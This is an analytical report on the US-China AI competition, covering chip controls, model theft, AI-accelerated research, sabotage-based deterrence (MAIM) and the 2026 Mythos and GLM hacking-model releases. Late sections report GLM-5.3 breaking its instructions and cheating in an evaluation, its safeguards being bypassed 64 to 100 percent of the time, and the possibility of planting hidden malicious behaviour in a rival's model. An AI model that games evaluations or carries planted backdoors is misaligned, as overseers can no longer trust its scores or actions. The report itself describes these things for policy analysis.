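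They can also buy from US companies. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That averages $83 million per lab, a large sum for companies like MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research computing in a year. The purchases include some practice environments, but nobody has published a separate figure for those.

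The estimate may be too high. Huxiu puts the total Chinese budget for advanced training data at one to two billion yuan (roughly $150 million to $300 million). The two figures conflict unless they cover different kinds of data.

Sales to Chinese customers lend support to the House Homeland Security Committee's finding about American data suppliers. Guancha's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as American vendors with Chinese customers. Their other customers include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A Chinese lab that hires one of these vendors therefore gets help from people who know what the leading labs want, even if they never share any examples made for those labs.

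Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants companies with US government contracts to stop working for Chinese firms on a Pentagon blacklist. Competitors have criticised Mercor too, though they would benefit if it lost customers, and its chief executive denies helping anyone copy American models (Kulikova, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). Only about 2 percent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from China, so it could easily give up those customers. Chinese labs would then have to use worse data for a while. But China has the skilled people and money to build practice environments, so a ban would probably delay its labs by months, not years.

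### People and secrets

Much of a frontier lab's know-how is in its researchers' heads. The leaders have an advantage because they pay more and because most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, as Ho notes. But China trains many researchers who never leave, and its labs publish much of what they learn. Hiring someone from an American company might save a Chinese lab months of failed experiments, but probably only once, since that person's knowledge of the company's methods soon goes out of date.

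American politicians worry more about theft. At a House hearing in June 2026, some witnesses said decades of stolen technology had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (IANS, 2026) reports that lawmakers named hacking and commercial investment as other ways China obtains American technology. Measures that make Chinese researchers feel unwelcome could easily backfire by sending home people who would otherwise stay in the United States.

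Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued soon after R1's release that such theft had already made the American lead insecure. In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he assumes that very powerful AI arrives soon, and reasons as follows:

1. When AI first speeds up the labour of AI research tenfold, American companies will have weak security, perhaps enough to stop criminals but not a determined state.
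2. By the time AI outperforms top human experts, security will be somewhat better, but China will probably steal the model anyway.
3. Security will probably be good enough to prevent theft only when AI is far more capable than any human.
4. The United States and China will therefore have roughly equal models during the critical period, whatever Chinese labs can build for themselves.
5. The main difference between them will be how much computing power they have to run those models.

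By this argument, DeepSeek's success changed little, because the lead it seemed to threaten would have been lost anyway. Greenblatt accepts that a stronger Chinese industry could put a stolen model to use faster, but still thinks better security is worthwhile.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that theft will succeed so often. Chinese labs' published models have remained months behind the latest American ones, which suggests that those labs were not working from stolen copies. But this is limited evidence about what the Chinese government could do, since a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret. A thief would also have to keep stealing, because it would fall behind again each time the victim trained a new model.

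Greenblatt concludes that chip controls are especially important but must cover chips for running models as well as for training them. The January 2026 rule does the opposite. Generating text depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read a model's weights from memory, which the H200 does very well. If China stole a frontier model, the 600,000 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would be well suited to running it.

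### AI that speeds up AI research

A leader with more compute normally keeps a constant head start, but that head start could grow if AI does much of the research. Companies with more chips can run more copies of their best model as researchers and test more of the ideas those copies produce. In April 2026 Ho thought the gains from using AI this way were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years.

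It may have changed sooner. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Progress may have sped up less on tasks where success is hard to define.

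Suppose a leader doubles its pace while a follower L months behind continues at the old one. For the first L months, the follower is still catching up with levels the leader reached before it sped up, so the measured lag doesn't change. After *t* months, where *t* is at least L, the lag is

(t + L) / 2 months.

A follower that starts five months behind would be 8.5 months behind after a year and 14.5 months behind after two. A recent speed-up would take months to affect the lag measurably, so the steady lags that AISI and others measured in 2026 are weak evidence against one.

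But a follower may also speed up. If the leader's faster pace came entirely from the quality of its AI, the follower would get the same benefit when it reached that quality five months later, and its lag would stay at five months. The follower could also use American models on general sale, or another company's published weights. But if the speed-up depends on running huge numbers of copies and experiments, a follower with a tenth of the chips would get much less of it, and the lag would grow.

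The model and the chips probably both matter for automated research. A follower can eventually copy the model but not the chips, so automated research should make a compute advantage more valuable than it was when DeepSeek released V3. This effect could be smaller if the leader's own rules make it wait before using each new model for research.

### What would show that chips no longer matter

Analysts disagree less about which bottleneck is most important than about how long it will last.

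| Analyst | Main bottleneck | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI (April 2026) | Compute; copying and better methods narrow the gap but probably can't close it | Gap unlikely to narrow much for two to three years; uncertain after that |
| Greenblatt (early 2025) | Compute, ahead of the time needed to adapt stolen models and skill in using them | If very powerful AI arrives soon |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (January 2025) | Access to millions of chips | 2026–2027 |
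| Logan Wright, Rhodium (November 2026) | Financing, ahead of chips | The long run |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu (quoted April 2026) | None named; the gap "may" be "actually widening" | At the time of the remark |

Tang's remark deserves some weight because it does little to promote a Chinese AI company, though it might help attract government support. The lag in months could still be stable if Tang meant the gap in ability. Ho and Wright can both be right, because money may limit China more than chips do once it can make or import enough of them.

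Chips hold a developer back if it would buy more at the world price but can't get them. If Chinese companies declined to buy H200s while the US and Chinese governments both allowed the sale, that would be the clearest sign that chips no longer held them back. The H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong are not such a sign, because Beijing is blocking their delivery. Equal chip rental prices inside and outside China would be further evidence that the constraint had ended.

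Chips may also remain scarce in China but stop mattering much. A Chinese lab with a tenth of an American lab's compute might be the first to reach an important new capability, and more than once. That would contradict Ho's view that efficiency cannot make up for a tenfold gap.

The November rule may provide a test of how much chips matter. Data centres abroad that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get licences. If they cut those customers off, Chinese labs will lose computing power at a known date, and models trained afterwards should start to appear by mid-2027. If those models are no further behind than K3.1 Pro was, chips probably matter less than Ho and Amodei believe, unless Chinese chipmakers or smugglers have replaced the lost computing power.

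## What cheaper training does to deterrence between states

The giant data centres that keep American companies ahead are also easy for a rival state to find and attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this vulnerability. It argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built such a system might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. Other states would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

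Hendrycks and colleagues envisage states escalating their attacks, perhaps beginning by secretly corrupting a rival's training run, then moving on to open cyberattacks, and eventually striking data centres or the power plants that supply them. They think the world is already close to this situation, but that keeping it stable takes work. They want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals check what the computers are doing.

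MAIM applies only to states, because threats are unlikely to deter terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rely on nonproliferation to keep dangerous capabilities from them. The two approaches conflict, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains, because a laboratory's security has to be strong enough to stop non-state thieves but weak enough for foreign governments to watch the project and sabotage it. A developer that catches up cheaply and publishes its weights gives them to terrorists as well as governments, which can ruin nonproliferation even if deterrence between states remains intact.

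Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the argument as three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

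The argument is supposed to support a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. The recommendation is to try to get both countries to advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage, on the grounds that this is the safest likely path. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation, for example because the threats might lead to nuclear war.

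Delaney gives the claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, which makes the prediction about 25 percent likely. The low cost of matching American models mainly affects the first claim, because China would lose its power only if the gap in capability were large. If Chinese leaders were confident of matching each American model within months, the first probability might fall to, say, 40 percent, which would lower the prediction's probability to about 14 percent. But the United States would then be less able to dominate China, so there would be less need for MAIM.

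### What sabotage requires

To work as a deterrent, sabotage must delay the leader substantially, and whether it does depends on four conditions. Cheap training affects these conditions very differently depending on whether it lowers the cost of advancing the frontier or only the cost of copying existing models.

| Condition | If a new frontier needs a tenth of the compute | If only copying is cheap |
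|---|---|---|
| The attacker can find the project | Harder, since many more sites are big enough | The leader still needs a giant site |
| The attacker can damage it | Harder, since the developer can use several sites | Little change |
| The damage costs real time | Less time, since a small spare cluster can take over | Little change if the attacker destroys chips |
| The developer cannot quickly rebuild from copies | Rebuilding is faster | A leader that lost its models could restart from a follower's |

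If a frontier project needed only a tenth as many chips, its site would still be conspicuous from a satellite, but an attacker would have to work out which of many such sites mattered. At a hypothetical 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a site with 1.5 million H100s uses about 2.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. A site with a tenth as many would use 210 megawatts. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would need about 3 megawatts at the same rate. A frontier project could hide in an ordinary commercial building only if the number of chips fell by a factor closer to a thousand.

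More sites also make it more likely that at least one survives. Suppose an attack has a 90 percent chance of disabling any given site. A developer with one suitable site has a 10 percent chance of keeping it, while a developer with ten has a 65 percent chance of keeping at least one. The 65 percent figure assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. If all ten sites run the same software, one piece of malware might disable them all.

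Past sabotage suggests that complete success is rare. The Stuxnet worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

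Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A project that needed a tenth of the chips would be easier to bury and could go longer without new supplies, which would weaken both arguments.

The time a developer needs to recover from an attack might change the most. A developer normally saves copies of a model during training, so an attacker who corrupts the run destroys only the work since the last good copy. Destroying the chips does more damage. Suppose an attacker does this halfway through a 90-day run on 1.5 million chips, and the developer has a spare cluster of 150,000. Finishing the run there would take 450 days. If the whole run needed only a tenth of the compute, finishing would take 45 days,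 and the threat of such a short delay might not deter anyone.

MIRI reports that in two sets of war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The sample is small and the players were guessing at what sabotage could do, but the result suggests that MAIM might slow the race rather than halt it.

A developer that found a way to train with a tenth of the compute might use the savings to train a smarter model rather than spread its project over more sites. Amodei has said that companies tend to use efficiency gains this way. The developer would then keep its giant data centre and remain as exposed as before. To become safer, it would have to accept a weaker model than its rivals could train, and few companies would do that unless a government made them.

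The evidence from DeepSeek mostly concerns the other case, in which only copying is cheap. MAIM is supposed to deter bids to get far ahead of everyone else, which cannot succeed by copying existing models. Of these bids, Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. Even if each training run were cheap, this would take enormous computing power for experiments and for running the AI researchers. DeepSeek's $6 million run is therefore weak evidence about how vulnerable such a project would be.

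Some kinds of sabotage would work as well against a small project as against a large one. Delaney points out that China could insert hidden malicious behaviour into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for anything military.

Cheap training is a bigger problem for MIRI's alternative to MAIM. MIRI thinks a threat against automated AI research would come too late, so it proposes drawing the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These are easier to monitor, but any limit on cluster size would have to fall as training became more efficient. Inspectors would eventually face the problem Toner describes with uranium, where smaller and smaller amounts are dangerous and more and more people have enough.

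Dispersal could also leave states with only the more violent threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence would depend solely on threatening missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. Governments no longer rule out such strikes. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, although attacking those is far less risky than attacking one in the United States or China.

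### Whether rivals can see each other's progress

Finding a data centre is easier than knowing what its owner is doing with it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes a government could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack without cause. Or it might overlook a real bid because the rival had found a better algorithm that required no new buildings. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely, because a government that expects a rival to dominate it permanently if it waits too long may attack on weak evidence. A rival that knows this may attack first.

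Arnold uses DeepSeek's R1 as an example of progress that a count of chips would miss, and cites a report that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. The Modern War Institute at West Point also treats DeepSeek, along with the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, as evidence that rivals misjudge each other's technology. It contrasts both with the Soviet atomic test of 1949, when British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Air sampling will not reveal that a laboratory has built superintelligence, and even in 1949 some senior American officials at first doubted the evidence from the filters.

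DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company hid very little. A month before R1 came out, it published V3's design, the number of chips used to train it and the cost of the final training run. People who were surprised by R1 had mostly overlooked this public information. R1 also only matched a model that OpenAI was already selling, whereas MAIM requires spies to notice a project that is about to surpass all others.

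Two cases from 2026 support Arnold better. Outsiders still do not know which chips Moonshot used to train Kimi K3, even though the company announced and published the model. Anthropic's staff used a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company told the public it existed. A foreign government would have needed spies or hackers inside Anthropic to learn about it during those weeks.

China may well have spies in American AI labs. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most labs "remarkably lax", and Arnold agrees about American labs but expects Chinese ones to be much harder to infiltrate. If so, China can learn more about American projects than the United States can about Chinese ones, and American officials will be more prone to guess. Spying also makes each side suspicious, because an agent who can monitor a model's progress may be able to steal its design.

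Open weights partly make up for this imbalance, as Arnold acknowledges. American analysts can download a Chinese model and test it for as long as they like. Publishing the weights therefore makes deterrence slightly easier, although it harms nonproliferation. But analysts can't learn from published weights what a lab has kept back, and a state secretly pursuing superintelligence would keep back its best model.

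Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the observability objection in three ways. They say that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. Finally, they deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring retaliation, yet nobody has taken the grid down. They argue that a state that misjudges how far it can go will learn this from an early, mild act of sabotage.

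The first reply is correct, but it does not show that threats of sabotage reduce the danger. Evidence from 2026 weakens the second. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic was gradual, and it is hard to name a week when China should have intervened. METR also needed Anthropic's internal data to detect it. A rival government would have had to steal the same data, and might still have been unsure whether the speed-up would continue.

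The third reply works better for attacks on power grids than for AI research. Everyone notices when a city loses electricity, so an attacker cannot approach that line unnoticed. But a developer can automate its research one task at a time, and each step looks like ordinary business. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor never does enough at once to justify a response.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that AI-assisted inspections could help if AI one day needed less compute or fewer large sites. An AI system could examine a developer's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement, without revealing secrets. Arnold objects that the tools do not exist and may arrive too late. MIRI adds that the plan is circular because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to sabotage violators, but that threat is not credible unless they already have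 inspections to detect violations.

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a reader defending MAIM suggests that a state could threaten any project that tried to build a large underground data centre. Spies and satellites could probably detect the digging. The threat wouldn't deter a project small enough to fit in existing buildings, so it would become less useful as frontier training became cheaper.

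### Whether near parity is safer

Hendrycks and Schmidt began their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, with R1, which they called a "dangerous inflection point". They then recalled that the American atomic monopoly gave way to a balance in which neither superpower dared attack the other. This history suggests that a rival catching up might ultimately improve stability.

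MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than it seems. As Mazarr explains, nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. MAIM, by contrast, depends on each side being able to cripple the other's AI by striking first. Two nuclear powers with missiles on hidden submarines can safely wait during a crisis, but two AI powers with exposed data centres might not be able to.

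There are better reasons to think near parity helps. A state that expects to stay close behind has little reason to fear domination, and so little reason to risk war. Wildeford and Delaney note that from 2022 to 2025 China was only about six months behind, and that AI advanced slowly enough for governments to absorb the changes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) mentions deliberately preserving a balance of capabilities as one way to make preventive war less likely. Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM that includes staying roughly even in AI.

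The chance to copy the leader's AI gives the follower another reason for restraint. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let Americans reach human-level AI first, expecting to copy it and then make better use of it. Sabotage would destroy what China was waiting to copy, so its leaders would prefer espionage.

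This creates a conflict between nonproliferation and deterrence. Chip controls, better security and withheld models make it harder for China to catch up. If they succeed, China has more to fear from an American breakthrough and less to lose by sabotaging it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid the conflict by aiming their proposed chip controls at terrorists and rogue states rather than great powers, but actual American controls are aimed mainly at China.

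But a short lag could become a large gap in capability. Suppose the leader is five months ahead when automated research makes its progress ten times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the point where the speed-up began, the leader will have made 50 months' worth of progress at the old pace. A follower that foresees this would have to act within those five months, if at all, when it knows least about what the leader has built.

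Near parity also means that sabotage can put the trailing state ahead, rather than just bring it close to even. If China is seven months behind and delays American AI by six, it is still one month behind. If it starts only four months behind, the same attack puts it two months ahead. American leaders would probably see that as a bid for dominance and retaliate. Delaney likewise expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while racing ahead with its own.

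That calculation assumes the attacker can keep advancing alone. A follower that mainly copies would slow down as soon as the leader did, so it could not take the lead by attacking. Near parity is therefore safer when the follower depends on the leader than when both can advance independently. Chinese labs fall somewhere in between, since they seem to save a lot by copying but also do original research. If they came to rely less on copying, the same lag of a few months would become more dangerous.

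A close contest may also encourage both sides to take risks. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will grow as AI improves. *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI*, published by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, warned in spring 2025 that Washington might respond to China being closer than expected by investing more in military AI, which could prompt Beijing to do the same. American spending on AI rose enormously afterwards, but companies had strong commercial reasons to spend more anyway.

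Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view from Brundage. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals have, so a fast race could be safer than a slow one if governments can observe each other's progress. Cheap training might help by spreading knowledge of what is possible, but it also lets more developers approach the frontier, which gives every government more projects to watch. The growing number of projects probably matters more, because knowing what a method can do doesn't help a government much in finding out who is using it.

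Much of this would matter less if superintelligence could not overcome nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that it could not do so reliably. A state could never test a plan to destroy every enemy missile at once, and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a country with far better AI still could not safely invade a nuclear power, so its rivals would have less reason to attack its data centres. Fearon worries more about individuals using AI to make biological weapons, which nuclear deterrence does not prevent.

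Fearon's argument can reassure governments only if they believe it. Mueller stresses that leaders act on their expectations, so the fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if such a strike were impossible. Leaders could also make the opposite error. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers without concrete evidence will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make preventive war less likely but also lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

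Some of MAIM's critics would rather defend against sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, while dispersing and hardening their data centres in case either side breaks its promise. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise call for a resilient AI industry and defences against any weapons a rival's AI produces. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a secretive race behind heavy defences would cause panic.

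If frontier training became ten times cheaper, dispersal would cost less and sabotage would be less effective. That would make Mazarr's strategy easier to carry out and MAIM harder, whichever governments preferred. But dispersal would also protect a state that really was trying to dominate everyone else, which is the strongest reason to regret losing MAIM.

### Having a model and using it in war

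Long before superintelligence, AI could give one army an ordinary advantage over another. If rivals could cheaply train comparable models, an advantage that came from having a better model would erode quickly, while one that came from using models well would erode more slowly.

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains why armed forces adopt some innovations faster than others by looking at how much money each one takes and how much they have to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both, so few navies mastered them. Cheap AI models lower only the financial barrier. An army that downloads a model for free still has to decide which officers may rely on it, retrain them and change how orders pass down the ranks.

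Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become harder to copy. Before the First World War, Germany could soon build battleships to match Britain's. China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter, even with espionage, because modern weapons are much more complex. Much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of engineers and organisations, which spies cannot easily steal.

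Model weights are an exception to this rule. They work just as well for someone who doesn't know how the developer made them, so a published model transfers far more than a stolen blueprint. Gilli and Gilli's argument still applies to everything else a military needs to use the model. To choose targets or plan supplies, an AI system needs several things that don't come with a downloaded model: sensors, secure networks, military data that no public model was trained on, and people who can tell when the system is wrong.

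A published model also gives a state no advantage over an enemy that can download it. If two armies have the same model, it benefits the one that is better organised or has more chips to run it on.

The Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that general technologies such as electricity took decades to spread, and that a country's ability to adopt them often mattered more than inventing them. Fearon thinks AI's most important military effect may be on arms production. Governments would have to overcome political and organisational obstacles to make factories much more efficient, and a better model would not remove those obstacles.

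The United States may not win a contest over adoption. In RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (2025), Huw Roberts argued that DeepSeek's models were not a turning point, and that China was more likely to surprise the United States by using cheap, good models throughout its economy. China was already ahead in installing industrial robots and in using generative AI in business. Success in factories would give China's army more suppliers who know how to use AI, but it does not prove that the army will adapt equally well.

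Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), at RAND, examine how AI could affect four military contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against defence. They conclude that the American military might have to change important aspects of how it traditionally operates. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) summarises their recommendations, which include using AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, and junior commanders who act on their own initiative. Cheap models would suit such a force, because it would need AI in thousands of places and could not put a frontier model in every drone.

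China's use of DeepSeek would be a good test of whether cheap models bring a military advantage, but the evidence is thin. Project Ploughshares reports that Chinese military analysts have claimed DeepSeek's models can already perform many military functions. It also suggests that low cost and rapid deployment may matter as much as capability in military use. That is plausible, but the analysts' claim is about what the models can do, and commentators in any country may exaggerate the value of a famous national product.

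Even proof that Chinese units had installed DeepSeek's models would not show that the models gave them an advantage. Better evidence would come from exercises in which units using the models planned faster or made fewer mistakes than similar units without them. It would also matter whether commanders kept using the models after the first serious error.

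## How long a withheld hacking capability stayed exclusive in 2026

Hackers can use a new AI model on the day it comes out, whereas an army may need years to reorganise around one. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public, which began the best test so far of how long a leader can keep a hacking capability to itself. By early September, anyone could download a Chinese model that Anthropic's own tests found nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack.

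### The restricted release

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic call Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain this ability, and criminals to get it through those models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and offered them up to $100 million in free use so they could find flaws in important software before criminals did.

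In April, Anthropic was still withholding details of more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found, because describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. This was sensible, but outsiders had to take much of the company's account on trust, and some suspected it of exaggerating.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) checks the claim against all the public evidence Epoch could find. It treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion on each.

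Anthropic was right about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the similar scores that sceptics had cited for the two models came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one defenders received, and several of the tests were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

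The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. But companies were also spending far more on the search, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw is probably easier than finding a new one.

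The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on their code before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits the results only partly to the model, and otherwise to the techniques that Mozilla's engineers developed for steering such models and filtering out their mistakes.

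In April, attackers could already use other models to look for flaws, so Anthropic's exclusive capability was mostly the ability to build exploits.

### The June export order

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview. It sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5 to selected organisations. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. In one test of complete attacks, it succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for Preview.

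Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Lawyers call a transfer to a foreigner inside the country a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned other companies that they might be making deemed exports if their software automatically passed requests to a controlled model and foreign employees could use that software. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide.

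Within three weeks, the government let American organisations it trusted use Mythos 5 and then dropped most of the remaining restrictions. In exchange, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* dates Fable 5's return to 1 July, 19 days after the order. Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organisations. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

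The order probably did little to keep hacking tools from criminals, because Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos 5 and put safeguards on Fable 5. But it took both models away from defenders, including American ones. The order's more useful result was the agreement that ended it, which gives officials earlier access to the next model and so more time to test it before its public release.

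### GLM-5.2

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to CAISI, while Anthropic's two models were switched off. Several commentators concluded that restricting Mythos had already failed. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that the new model matched Mythos at finding bugs. It called the model a direct test of whether locking down an American model slows adversaries, and its early answer was that it does not. Uren (2026) wrote in a Lawfare newsletter that open-weight models had made the debate about Mythos "moot". That week the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated.

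These verdicts came too early. GLM-5.2 may well have matched Mythos at finding bugs, a task on which Epoch AI could not show that Mythos had much of a lead. But the British and American institutes found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in overall hacking ability, and it had caught up only with models older than Mythos Preview.

The model was still useful to attackers. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy its safeguards were to get round. It also appealed to defenders. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security company Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work.

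### GLM-5.3

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company said the model was so capable that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that only selected security partners could use it in the meantime. Anthropic had imposed a similar but much longer restriction in April.

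Z.ai compared the model with Mythos 5 and published these results, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-building tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The first row is the least informative. In CyberGym, a model receives a description of a known flaw and has to crash the program, and Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest level the test can measure. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 on the other tests and gained less from extra time. With four more hours, it completed 25 more tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 66 more.

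Fasano and colleagues published a report on 29 September comparing GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On 17 September, CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may benefit if people think Chinese open-weight models are dangerous. In Z.ai's own results, Mythos 5 easily beat GLM-5.3. Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview, which suggests that GLM-5.3 is weaker than Anthropic's comparison implies. "Comparable to Mythos Preview" is a fair description of the results of Anthropic's test, but it may be too generous to GLM-5.3 in general.

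*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 carried out some multi-stage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular, but broke its instructions and cheated to reach correct answers in a separate evaluation. The cheating would not deter a criminal from using the model, but it is another reason for caution about such models' scores, which can overstate their skill unless testers check how they got each answer.

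The difference in safeguards is much clearer than the difference in skill. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Two weeks of extra work had evidently not made GLM-5.3 hard to misuse. Even strong safeguards would have helped only until somebody removed them with further training.

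### Counting the months

How long Mythos Preview's abilities stayed exclusive depends on what counts as losing them.

| What became available | Date | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, on public sale with safeguards | 9 June | 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, possibly as good at finding flaws | 16 June | Just over 2 months |
| GLM-5.3, about as good at building exploits in Anthropic's test | By 6 September | At most 5 months |
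| Kimi K3.1 Pro, about as good as Mythos 5 in simulated networks | 4 November | Almost 7 months |

The third row matters most to someone worried about criminals. Blanco says that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month on 6 October, so they were released before 6 September. Anthropic and the House committees also say five months, although nearly six had passed when Anthropic published its findings.

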